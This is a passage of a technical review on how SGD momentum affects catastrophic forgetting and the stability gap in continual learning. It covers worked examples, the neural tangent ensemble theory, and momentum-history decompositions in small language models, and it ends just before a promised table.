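Training code does not normally reset the momentum buffer when the data change, so the first updates on task 2 still contain gradients from task 1. Suppose a single weight, trained with β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, has had a gradient of 1 on task 1 long enough for the buffer to level off at 10. Training then switches to task 2, where the gradient is −1.

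With an empty buffer, the weight would start to rise immediately. With the old buffer, the first update uses 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the next five use 6.2, 4.6, 3.1, 1.8 and 0.6. Because these are all positive, the weight keeps falling for six steps, by 0.24 in total, even though every new gradient pushes it up. It starts to rise at the seventh step. With β = 0.99, the buffer would have levelled off at 100 and the weight would have kept falling for 68 steps.

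The buffer is rarely this full at the end of a task. Once the weights are near a minimum, gradients from different batches point in different directions and mostly cancel. If the gradient on task 1 had alternated between 1 and −1, the buffer would have swung between about 0.53 and −0.53, and the weight would have reversed direction at the first step of task 2. With random gradients, the buffer is typically 2.3 times the size of a single gradient at β = 0.9 and 7.1 times at β = 0.99, compared with 10 and 100 times for a steady gradient. The old buffer therefore matters most when task 1 ends while the weights are still moving steadily, and little when the gradients already mostly cancel.

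### The momentum sweeps

The most direct evidence on momentum and forgetting comes from *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla, 2024), which treats a network as a large ensemble of small classifiers. In this theory, momentum counts past data more than once, so the researchers expected it to harm retention.

They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on five Permuted MNIST tasks in a row, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128. They varied the momentum coefficient β between 0 and 1 and did not reset the momentum buffer between tasks. For each β, they measured accuracy on task 1 right after training on it and again after task 5, using ten random seeds. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with β, and no value above zero did better than plain SGD. This measures forgetting only on the first task, not the average over all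 earlier tasks. The paper does not give the number of epochs per task.

Benjamin and colleagues repeated the sweep on Split CIFAR-100 with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. The networks learned ten classes at a time for 100 epochs per task, and a mask on the output layer limited each answer to the current task's ten classes. They report similar trends for both networks, so the effect is not limited to MLPs or shuffled pixels.

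The CIFAR-100 comparison, however, measures forgetting as the gap between accuracy on the immediately preceding task and accuracy on the first task, both tested after the whole sequence. This gap can also be small if the network has forgotten both tasks. The paper gives no learning rate for these runs, so the effective step sizes can't be calculated.

Ashley and colleagues found that networks trained with lower momentum forget less, although Ratcliff's brief check in 1990 had shown only small differences. Benjamin and colleagues, writing later, thought that earlier empirical studies had missed the effect.

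### Emptying the buffer between tasks

Benjamin and colleagues ran the Permuted MNIST sweep again but reset the momentum buffer to zero whenever the task changed. Forgetting, which had risen steadily with β, became non-monotonic, and networks with β near 0.99 could perform well.

Resetting the momentum buffer doesn't change the effective step size, which at β = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01 is 1, a hundred times that of plain SGD. If a large effective step size alone caused heavy forgetting, the reset should not have helped much. So at high β, some of the forgetting in the original sweep came from what the buffer carried over from the previous task.

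This result also limits Benjamin and colleagues' general claim that any momentum harms retention. Their evidence supports the claim when the momentum buffer carries over from task to task, but when the buffer was reset, more momentum was not always worse. They report results with the reset only for the MLP on Permuted MNIST, so it is unknown whether the convolutional networks would have behaved the same way.

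### Momentum or a larger step?

The learning rate stayed at 0.01 throughout the Permuted MNIST sweeps, so two other things changed along with β.

Under the standard update rule, momentum with β = 0.9 raised the effective step size from 0.01 to 0.1. Larger steps move the weights further from the old solution, as Mirzadeh and colleagues argued, so plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 might have forgotten as much as SGD with β = 0.9.

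Benjamin and colleagues note that momentum also improved performance on a single task, so part of the rise in the forgetting score may reflect better learning, as with the invented networks A and B.

*Reaching for Resilience* (Obis, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, shows how strongly β and the learning rate can trade off. Obis trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 400 units on four Rotated MNIST tasks, with 500 steps per task, and kept data from earlier tasks in the training mix. The table shows average accuracy at the end of training, over five runs.

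| Learning rate | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.3% | 39.2% | 67.0% |
| 0.01 | 67.2% | 75.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 92.2% | 94.5% | 96.7% |

Two pairs of settings in this table have equal effective step sizes, and the final accuracies within each pair are close. Plain SGD reached 67.2% at a learning rate of 0.01, and β = 0.9 reached 67.0% at 0.001. Plain SGD reached 92.2% at 0.1, and β = 0.9 reached 91.7% at 0.01. For final accuracy, momentum did little more than multiply the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the value in the Permuted MNIST sweep, raising β from 0 to 0.9 added 24 points. A sweep of β at one learning rate can therefore compare networks that have learned very different amounts, although the size of the effect may not carry over to the experiments of Benjamin and colleagues, which used a different network, tasks and training length.

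A fair test would hold the effective step size, $\eta/(1-\beta)$, constant. It could compare plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 with β = 0.9 at 0.01 and β = 0.99 at 0.001, train each on a sequence of tasks without the old data, and report learning accuracy beside forgetting. No published experiment appears to have done this for lasting forgetting, so it seems untested whether momentum itself makes networks forget more, beyond its effect on the step size.

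Ashley and colleagues stopped training on each task once the network reached a set accuracy, which removes most of the difference in learning, but they too kept the learning rate fixed as they varied β.

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rate in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks on long sequences of tasks, each containing a few classes chosen at random from a small image dataset, so classes recurred. They suspected that momentum would interfere with learning by mixing gradients from the previous task with those from the current one. Plain SGD built up accuracy over the sequence at every learning rate they tried, provided that a mask kept the output layer from changing its scores for classes absent from the current task. SGD with momentum could also build up accuracy, but it was more sensitive to the settings. The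 mask complicates this comparison, and recurring classes let a network relearn what it has forgotten. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of plain SGD is not limited to one learning rate.

### The temporary drop after a switch

Accuracy on old tasks often falls sharply just after a task switch and then partly or fully recovers. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) named this drop the stability gap. Most earlier studies had missed it because they tested networks only at the end of each task, not after every training step.

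*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the stability gap even in joint training, where the network keeps training on data from all earlier tasks along with the new data, so missing data does not explain the gap. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same in networks that learn from rewards. In joint training the final solution suits all the tasks, so the drop must come from the path the weights take to reach it. Momentum changes that path, so it could affect the stability gap.

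In the main experiment of the Delft thesis, Obis fixed the learning rate at 0.1, varied β and tested the network at every step. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| β | Effective step size | Average accuracy at the end | Average depth of the drop | Lowest accuracy on old tasks | Steps until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 91.8% | 2.3 points | 87.4% | 221 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 93.5% | 2.3 points | 89.3% | 209 |
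| 0.5 | 0.2 | 94.5% | 2.2 points | 90.5% | 196 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 95.6% | 3.1 points | 91.1% | 195 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 96.6% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 166 |

The depth of the drop hardly changed up to β = 0.5. At β = 0.9 the drop was more than twice as deep as with plain SGD, but it ended sooner. The network with β = 0.9 had learned more before each switch, so even its lowest accuracy, 90.1%, was above plain SGD's 87.4%. As in the Permuted MNIST sweep, momentum is confounded with effective step size, which rose tenfold from the top row to the bottom.

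A comparison at equal effective step sizes does exist for the stability gap, apparently by coincidence. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, chose each optimiser's learning rate by accuracy. On four of their five benchmarks they used 0.1 for plain SGD and 0.01 for β = 0.9, so both had an effective step size of 0.1. They trained for 200 to 800 steps per task, always on old data as well as new, and tested accuracy on the first task at every step. They also repeated the momentum runs with the buffer reset at each task switch.

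Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 here have five tasks of two classes each. Split mini-ImageNet has five tasks of ten classes each. Domain CIFAR-100 has three tasks that share the same 20 broad categories, but each task has different kinds of object within them. The table shows the average drop in first-task accuracy after a switch, as a share of first-task accuracy just before the switch.

| Benchmark | Plain SGD | β = 0.9 | β = 0.9 with buffer reset |
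|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 3.4% | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 24.1% | 42.5% | 23.0% |
| Split mini-ImageNet | 33.2% | 40.9% | 33.5% |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 23.2% | 21.4% |

Momentum made the drop much deeper on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, although both optimisers had almost the same accuracy at the end of each task, about 99% on Split MNIST and 89% on Split CIFAR-10. Neither a larger step nor better learning can explain the difference on these two benchmarks. On Split mini-ImageNet the difference is within the variation between the five runs, and on Domain CIFAR-100 there is none. Momentum can therefore deepen the stability gap by itself, but doesn't always.

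Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the deeper drops to overshooting, as in the one-weight example. They also cite work on CIFAR images in which a straight, low-loss path connected the old solution to the new one, but SGD with momentum left that path at every switch.

Resetting the momentum buffer removed the whole difference between momentum and plain SGD on Split CIFAR-10 but did almost nothing on Split MNIST. Nearly all of the damage on Split MNIST came at the first switch. Accuracy on the digits 0 and 1 fell briefly to almost zero with or without a reset, while under plain SGD it dropped by about 10%. Telling 0 from 1 is easy, so the gradients had probably shrunk to almost nothing by the switch, leaving little in the buffer to reset. The overshoot would then have come from gradients that accumulated in the buffer after the switch.

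In joint training these drops are temporary, because the old data bring accuracy back up. In sequential training without the old data, a drop in the first few steps could become permanent. *STABLE* (2026), which proposes an optimiser that restricts weight changes more strongly after a task switch, argues that a substantial part of lasting forgetting may happen in these first steps.

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found that changing the momentum had no significant effect on a different kind of forgetting, in which a network loses its memory of particular training examples as training continues on others. The paper tested this with image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its explanation is that this forgetting takes so many steps that the short time a gradient stays in the momentum buffer hardly matters. But the images all came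 from the same collection, so the network never faced a sudden change of task.

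## Why might SGD without momentum retain more?

Benjamin and colleagues expected momentum to be harmful because of a theory called the neural tangent ensemble. In this theory, each weight of a network acts as one classifier, and training determines how much each classifier counts. If the classifiers never change, a rule close to plain SGD produces the same final network whatever order the tasks arrive in. This explains well how a network could avoid favouring its latest task, but the argument against momentum is weaker because most of it applies equally to a larger learning rate.

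### When the order of the data stops mattering

An ensemble averages the predictions of several classifiers, using ensemble weights that add up to 1. In a Bayesian ensemble, each classifier's ensemble weight is its posterior probability, which measures how plausible the classifier is given the data so far. The calculation starts from a prior probability $p(f_i)$ for each classifier $f_i$. It multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct labels, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For datasets $D_1$ to $D_T$:

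$$p(f_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_T) \propto p(f_i)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(D_t \mid f_i)$$

A product is the same in any order, so the final ensemble weights don't depend on which task came first.

Suppose three classifiers start with equal prior probabilities and each task consists of a single labelled image.

| Classifier | Likelihood, task 1 | Likelihood, task 2 | Weight after task 1 | Weight after task 1, then 2 | Weight after task 2 | Weight after task 2, then 1 |
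|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Both orders end with 65% of the weight on classifier 2, which does reasonably well on both tasks. Training on the two images together gives the same result.

The ensemble can still get worse at task 1. The probability it gives to the correct label of the first image falls from 0.67 after task 1 to 0.55 after task 2, which would count as forgetting under the usual score. Joint training would also end at 0.55. The ensemble avoids only the extra loss that comes from learning the tasks one after the other.

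Even with exact Bayesian updating, a model can forget a lot. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates a single number this way. The observations in task 1 scatter around −1 and those in task 2 around 1. After 110 observations of each, the estimate is near 0, which suits neither task. After 20 observations of task 1 and 200 of task 2, it is about 0.8. Kessler and colleagues call this forgetting and attribute it to the model, which can represent only one value.

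*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proved that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, even when the model is wrong for the data. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of forgetting. In that paper, a model forgets if training on examples it generated itself, which contain nothing new, changes its predictions on average. Under that definition, the estimate's drift from −1 to 0 is not forgetting, because new evidence caused it.

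For neural networks, the practical obstacle is the posterior, which normally covers every possible setting of the weights. Kessler and colleagues tried to pass it from task to task in a network with only 10 hidden units, on five simple two-class problems. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that many researchers treat as the gold standard, then fitted a smooth distribution to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. The network classified the test data perfectly when trained on all five tasks together, but it forgot when trained on them in sequence, because the fitted distribution had left out regions needed for later tasks.

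Benjamin and colleagues avoid this problem by placing the posterior over the parts of one network, whose own weights store the ensemble weights without extra memory.

### How one network becomes an ensemble

Take a network with reference weights $W_0$, and let $\Delta w_i$ be the amount by which weight $i$ now differs from its reference value. Let $z = \sum_i |\Delta w_i|$ be the total movement, and let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference network gives to label $y$ for input $x$. For small movements:

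$$p(y \mid x) \approx p_0(y \mid x) + \sum_i \Delta w_i\, \frac{\partial p_0(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}$$

This is not yet an ensemble, because the derivatives are not probabilities and some of the $\Delta w_i$ are negative. Two rearrangements fix that. The first splits each $\Delta w_i$ into its size $|\Delta w_i|$ and its sign $s_i$. The second moves $p_0$ inside the sum, which is possible because the fractions $|\Delta w_i|/z$ add up to 1:

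$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_i \frac{|\Delta w_i|}{z}\left[\,p_0(y \mid x) + z\, s_i\, \frac{\partial p_0(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the neural tangent expert for weight $i$, and $|\Delta w_i|/z$ is its ensemble weight. To first order, the expert is the network that would result if weight $i$ alone had made the whole movement $z$. Its outputs sum to 1 over the labels, because any change that raises some probabilities lowers the others by the same total.

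The outputs must also be nonnegative. Let $L$ be an upper bound on the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights. By the theorem, if $zL < 1$, every expert outputs a valid probability distribution and the network equals the weighted ensemble, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the weight changes.

For example, a network might have two weights and two labels, cat and dog. For a certain photograph, the reference network gives cat a probability of 0.5, and raising either weight raises that probability at a rate of 5. The weights have moved by 0.03 and −0.01, so $z = 0.04$. Expert 1 gives cat 0.5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.7, and expert 2, whose weight moved down, gives it 0.3. Their ensemble weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the ensemble gives 0.6. The first-order formula gives the same answer, 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.6.

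### The Bayesian update is almost SGD

When a new labelled example arrives, the Bayesian ensemble multiplies each ensemble weight by the probability that the expert gave to the correct label. Let $\ell = -\log p_0$ be the reference network's loss on that example. The expert's probability is then $p_0$ times the factor $1 - z s_i\, \partial \ell/\partial w_i$. Since $p_0$ is the same for every expert, it cancels in the rescaling and only the factor matters:

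$$\frac{|\Delta w_i|}{z} \leftarrow \frac{|\Delta w_i|}{z}\left(1 - z\, s_i\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by $z s_i$ turns this into a rule for the weights themselves:

$$\Delta w_i \leftarrow \Delta w_i - z\,|\Delta w_i|\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}$$

This is SGD without momentum, on one example at a time, with a separate learning rate, $z|\Delta w_i|$, for each weight. After each step, the total movement is rescaled to $z$.

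In the cat and dog network, suppose the correct label is cat. The gradient of the loss is then −10 for both weights. The learning rates are 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012 and 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, so the movements change from 0.03 to 0.042 and from −0.01 to −0.006. Rescaling them so that their sizes sum to 0.04 gives 0.035 and −0.005. The ensemble weights are now 0.875 and 0.125, exactly what Bayes' rule gives for experts with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of cat rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

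Unlike ordinary SGD, the rule has to start from a small random perturbation, because a weight that has not moved has an ensemble weight of zero, and multiplying zero changes nothing. As long as $zL < 1$, the factor stays positive, so no $\Delta w_i$ changes sign. Training can only redistribute a fixed amount of movement among directions set at random at the beginning. The rule also does not allow averaging over a batch. If two examples multiply an ensemble weight by 1.4 and 0.6, their combined effect is a factor of 0.84, but their gradients average to zero, so a step on the average changes nothing.

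Benjamin and colleagues also point out that posterior probabilities are the best ensemble weights only when the experts are independent and one of them describes the data correctly. Experts that share a network and its training data are not independent. This lowers the accuracy the ensemble can reach but doesn't affect the result that order is irrelevant.

### Why a lazy network can still forget

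The guarantee requires every gradient to be computed at the reference network, even after further training. A lazy network trained with ordinary SGD does not meet this requirement. Its features are fixed, but the gradient of the loss also depends on the current error, which changes with every step.

A model with one weight $w$, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5 shows the difference. The weight starts at 0, and the two tasks have the targets $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Ordinary SGD, taking one step per task, moves $w$ to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the reverse order $w$ ends at 0.25, so in both cases it ends closer to the target of the latest task. If both gradients are computed at the starting point, the steps are +0.5 and −0.5, and $w$ ends at 0 in either order.

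Other analyses also suggest that fixed features don't prevent forgetting. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) assumes a constant tangent kernel and still derives forgetting that depends linearly on how far the weights have moved since the old task. Sanati and colleagues presented the same four observations to linear regression models in different orders. Exact Bayesian updating reached the same answer regardless of order, but gradient descent on a single set of weights did not. Benjamin and colleagues' description of the ensemble as a perfect continual learner therefore applies to their rule in a lazy network, but not to plain SGD in the same network.

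The derivation comes closer to ordinary SGD if the reference point moves along with the weights. If every weight stays at the same small distance from its reference value, the learning rates become equal and the rule reduces to SGD with the average gradient subtracted. But the experts then change during training, so an ensemble weight based on how an old version of an expert performed gives little information about the current version. The theory's guarantee therefore no longer holds in the only case where the theory matches ordinary training.

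### What happened in real networks

Benjamin and colleagues tested the rule with gradients frozen at the start of training. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a random starting perturbation of scale 0.001, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 24. The network's gradients quickly lost their correlation with the initial ones, and performance degraded rapidly as they did.

Changing gradients may not have been the only reason for the failure, because the run also broke other conditions of the theory. It used batches instead of single examples. If 0.001 was the standard deviation of the perturbation, the absolute changes to the network's 1.8 million weights added up to about 1,400 before training began, and the condition $zL < 1$ would require $L$ to be below 0.0007.

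The version that worked uses the current gradients:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the initial weights, with absolute values that add up to $z$.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of its loss at the current weights.
3. For each weight, compute the factor $q_i = 1 - \eta\, s_i\, \partial \ell/\partial w_i$.
4. Replace $\Delta w_i$ with $\Delta w_i\, q_i^{\kappa}$.
5. Rescale the movements so that their absolute values again add up to $z$, and optionally limit large changes.

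The tunable learning rate $\eta$ replaces $z$ in the theoretical rule. The exponent $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, reduces how much each example counts and so keeps the network closer to its starting point. On Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, the algorithm performed better with wider networks, both on single tasks and on the whole sequence.

Benjamin and colleagues take this as evidence that the original rule would work in an infinitely wide network, where current and starting gradients coincide. This is an extrapolation, since the rule with frozen gradients failed in the networks they trained. Other theories also predict a gain from width, so the gain isn't evidence for theirs in particular. Still, the experts changed less in wider networks, as their theory requires. Graldi and colleagues later found that width helps only when it reduces feature learning, which also supports the emphasis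 on laziness. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) classes the ensemble theory as a reinterpretation of continual learning for lazy networks.

### Does momentum count old data too often?

A Bayesian update multiplies in each example's likelihood once. Benjamin and colleagues argue that momentum over-counts the likelihood of past data because it reuses each gradient at later steps. They add that momentum makes the result depend on history, whereas a posterior does not.

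With β = 0.9, each gradient eventually counts ten times. If this holds for every example, the product contains each likelihood to the tenth power:

$$p(f_i) \prod_t p(D_t \mid f_i)^{10}$$

This product is still the same in any order, so over-counting by a constant factor can't make the ensemble favour its latest task. It makes the ensemble more confident, as if the dataset contained ten copies of every example.

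In the example with three classifiers, counting each image ten times puts more than 99.999% of the final weight on classifier 2. The final probability of the correct label is 0.60 instead of 0.55 on task 1, and 0.50 instead of 0.48 on task 2. But the ensemble also learned task 1 more thoroughly at first, reaching 0.79 instead of 0.67. Its forgetting score, the drop on task 1, is therefore 0.19 instead of 0.13, even though its final predictions are better on both tasks.

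Statisticians call this kind of over-counting a cold posterior. It raises the posterior to the power $1/T$, where the temperature $T$ is below 1, so counting ten times corresponds to $T = 0.1$. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this from a variant that applies the power only to the likelihood. The two are the same when all the prior probabilities are equal, as Benjamin and colleagues assume. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that over-counting often helps. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network made clearly better predictions at temperatures below 0.1 than at the correct temperature of 1. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. These results show that counting data exactly once is not always best for a real network,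 but they did not test retention, because they came from posteriors over whole networks, each on a single task.

Raising the learning rate has the same effect as over-counting every example by a constant factor. When steps are small, raising the term $1 - \eta s_i\,\partial\ell/\partial w_i$ to the tenth power is almost the same as multiplying $\eta$ by ten. Plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore over-counts about as much as SGD with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01. An ordinary network has no known learning rate at which each example counts exactly once. Repeated epochs also add to the count. In the Split CIFAR-100 runs of Benjamin and colleagues, even plain SGD trained on each image 100 times per task.

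Momentum does differ from a larger learning rate in its timing. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* shows that a gradient has had a fraction $1 - \beta^n$ of its full effect after taking part in $n$ updates. With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has had 10% of its effect and the tenth newest 65%. Momentum therefore underweights the most recent examples relative to older ones, which would slightly favour the old task in a network with fixed gradients. The effect of momentum depends on history, as Benjamin and colleagues mention, but in their idealised setting this dependence works against forgetting.

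Their experiment with the momentum buffer also fits the over-counting argument poorly. Resetting the buffer between tasks removes only the updates that recent gradients would have gone on to contribute. If each task lasts one epoch of 469 batches and β is 0.99, each gradient of task 1 has counted about 79 times on average by the reset, compared with 100 times without it. The over-counting is almost as severe, yet networks at β near 0.99 could perform well with the reset, so most of the harm at that setting must have had another cause.

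Comparisons at equal effective step sizes support the same conclusion. Each gradient then has the same total weight under momentum and plain SGD, but Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues still saw much deeper temporary drops with momentum on two of four benchmarks. Over-counting therefore can't explain that difference.

*Nested Learning* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that momentum retains too little information about past gradients. After many steps on a new task, the momentum buffer reflects only that task's gradients, so nothing keeps the weights from moving in directions that damage old tasks. This may explain why momentum fails to protect old tasks, but not why plain SGD would retain more, since plain SGD stores no past gradients at all.

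Sanati and colleagues varied momentum on a regression problem with no change of task, using their own measure of forgetting. The momentum value that trained the network fastest differed from the one that produced the least forgetting, and they argue that some forgetting helps a network adapt.

The more promising explanation lies outside the fixed-gradient theory. In a real network, gradients change as the weights move, so a gradient that was harmless to the old task when computed may damage it when momentum applies it again several steps later. Plain SGD avoids this problem because it uses each gradient immediately and does not store it. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) provides direct evidence from language models, where stored gradients and the current gradient push the probability of old answers in opposite directions.

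## Which of the gradients stored by momentum do the damage?

Most of the damage comes from gradients of the new task that are at least five updates old. Ruscio and colleagues found this by fine-tuning three small language models on one task and then another, and splitting each update into the parts contributed by different gradients. Emptying the momentum buffer when the task changes would hardly affect these gradients, because they are computed after the change. Emptying it later improved retention in their experiments, but the improvement was much smaller when they compared models that had learned the new task equally well.

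The models were Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (410, 135 and 600 million weights). Each trained for 600 updates to classify sentences as positive or negative, then for 128 updates to sort news texts by topic. Every answer was a single token, the unit of text that language models produce. The news task used new answer tokens in half of the runs and shared some with the sentiment task in the other half. Each combination of model and answer type was run with three random seeds, giving 18 runs. All used the optimiser Adam, which kept its stored gradients when the task changed.

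### Two ways to lose an answer

A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so it can lose an old answer in two ways. It can confuse the old answers with one another, or it can move probability to tokens that were never answers to the old task. Let $S$ be the set of old answers. The probability of the correct answer $y$ to input $x$ is then a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, S)\; p(S \mid x)$$

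The first factor is the probability of $y$ if the model must choose only from the old answers, and the second is the total probability of all old answers. The old-task loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors. Ruscio and colleagues call the two terms confusion and leakage.

In this invented example, the old answers are "good" and "bad", and "good" is correct. Losses are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

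| | P("good") | P("bad") | P(all other tokens) | Confusion | Leakage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the sentiment task | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| After the news task | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.41 |

The model has become slightly better at telling "good" from "bad", but it now almost never says either.

The real models changed in much the same way. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In two SmolLM2 runs, confusion fell by more than leakage rose, so the total loss on the old task decreased. Even in those runs, the model gave the correct old answer less often when it could choose from the whole vocabulary.

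The gap is clearest in the three Pythia runs with new answer tokens. The models' accuracy on sentiment fell from 84–88% to zero. When limited to the two old answers, the same models were still right on 63%, 78% and 81% of the texts.

Accuracy at choosing between the old answers dropped in 11 of the 12 Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, although the confusion loss fell in 10 of them. The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model that becomes less overconfident can lower its loss while getting more answers wrong. The models still kept much of their ability to tell the old answers apart.

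Leakage was greater with new answer tokens than with overlapping ones in all nine pairs of runs. The instructions for the news task changed along with the tokens, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In separate runs with other seeds, one pair showed the opposite order.

### History against the current gradient

Adam keeps a decaying average of past gradients, $m$, which plays the role of the momentum buffer. It also scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a new gradient $g$, the update is

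$$\Delta w = -P\,(0.9\, m_{\text{old}} + 0.1\, g)$$

where $P$ contains the step size for each weight. The term with $m_{\text{old}}$ is the history and the term with $g$ is the current gradient's share. The inner product of either term with the gradient of the leakage loss estimates how much that term alone raises or lowers leakage.

Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 of the runs and calculated these inner products at all 128 updates, using 32 test texts. In every replay, the history raised leakage in total and the current gradient lowered it. In one Pythia run with new answer tokens, the contributions in nats were:

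- history: +4.591
- current gradient: −0.675
- remainder: +0.624
- change in leakage: +4.540

Most of the remainder comes from the loss curving within a step, which a straight-line estimate ignores. A rise of 4.54 nats means the total probability of the old answers fell by a factor of about 94 on a typical text. The history's contribution was almost seven times as large as the current gradient's and in the opposite direction.

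In another Pythia run, with overlapping answers, the straight-line estimate got the direction wrong. The history contributed +0.667 and the current gradient −1.131, which predicts that leakage would fall by 0.464. Leakage actually rose by 0.136, because the remainder was +0.599. So the history's contribution can have a consistent sign across runs without explaining the whole change in each one.

To see how often curvature mattered, the researchers measured the loss along the path of individual updates in the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs. Of 96 test measurements at evenly sampled updates, 87 passed the numerical checks. Old-task loss rose by a large amount in 19 of these, and in 17 of those, the initial slope accounted for most of the rise. In the other two, curvature made the rise clearly worse, mainly because the loss curved upwards in the direction of the history.

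The stored gradients raised confusion in the three Pythia replays but lowered it in the four SmolLM2 replays, so the same gradients could reduce the probability of the old answers while helping the model tell them apart.

### How old the harmful gradients are

The history is a sum of gradients from earlier updates, so it can be split by age, meaning the number of updates since the model computed each gradient. The table shows how much leakage, in nats, each age group added in three runs with new answer tokens. The second column gives each group's share of the history's weight once the buffer is full, calculated from $\beta = 0.9$.

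| Source of the gradients | Share of weight | Pythia | SmolLM2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment task | – | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| News task, 1–4 updates old | 34% | −0.65 | +0.03 | −3.37 |
| News task, 5–16 updates old | 47% | +3.38 | +1.18 | +12.29 |
| News task, 17 or more updates old | 19% | +1.84 | +0.64 | +2.14 |
| Whole history | | +4.59 | +1.86 | +11.18 |

Both older groups of gradients raised leakage in all 13 replays. The youngest group lowered it in all except the SmolLM2 run in the table. Recent gradients therefore acted like the current one, and the harm came from the older ones.

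Almost every gradient passes through all three age groups as training continues, so its effect must change sign because something else changes in the meantime, such as the weights or the gradient of the old task. One possible cause is overshooting, as in the earlier one-weight example, where the momentum buffer carried the weight past its minimum. Each new gradient then pointed back, while the stored ones still pushed the weight forward. If overshooting on the news task lowers the probability of the old answers, the newest gradients would protect those answers and the older ones would harm them. Ruscio and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they caution that their analysis shows which age groups do the harm but not that age itself is the cause.

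The history's effect on the old-task loss changed from one update to the next. Between 77% and 84% of this variation came from changes in the angle between the history and the old task's gradient, and the rest came from changes in their sizes. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 replays, the history typically turned by about 26 degrees between consecutive updates, while the old task's gradient turned by less than 4 degrees.

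### What a reset at the task boundary would miss

The gradients left over from the sentiment task contributed between −0.04 and +0.13 nats in the 13 replays. In the Pythia run above, they accounted for 0.017 of the 4.540 nats of added leakage, or 0.4%. Emptying the buffer when the task changes removes only this part, because the buffer then refills with gradients from the news task. The estimate is rough, since a reset also changes the path the weights take afterwards.

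A reset at the boundary did help Benjamin and colleagues on Permuted MNIST with β near 0.99, but their optimiser retained old gradients for much longer. An inherited buffer takes 230 updates to lose 90% of its contents at β = 0.99, compared with 22 at β = 0.9. The finding in language models is closer to that of Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, who saw almost no benefit from a reset on Split MNIST at β = 0.9.

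The age analysis suggests emptying the buffer repeatedly during the new task, or using a lower β. At β = 0.9, 66% of the history's weight lies in gradients at least five updates old, but at β = 0.5 only 6% does. Either change would also affect how fast the model learns the new task, so any measurement of its benefit for retention has to account for that.

### Resets at a matched step length

The replays show associations in ordinary training. To test whether the stored gradients cause forgetting, Ruscio and colleagues emptied the momentum buffer at chosen points during the news task and compared the model with a copy that kept its buffer.

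Emptying the buffer normally shortens the next step. If the gradient has been steady, the update is only a tenth as long without the stored gradients, and a shorter step could reduce forgetting by itself. The researchers therefore scaled up the reset update, one block of weights at a time, to match the length of the original, so that the two copies moved the same distance in different directions. For that one step, this separates the effect of direction from the effect of step size. The momentum sweeps are hard to interpret because they change both.

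The table shows how a single update changed the test loss in three SmolLM2 runs, eight updates into the news task. Negative numbers are improvements.

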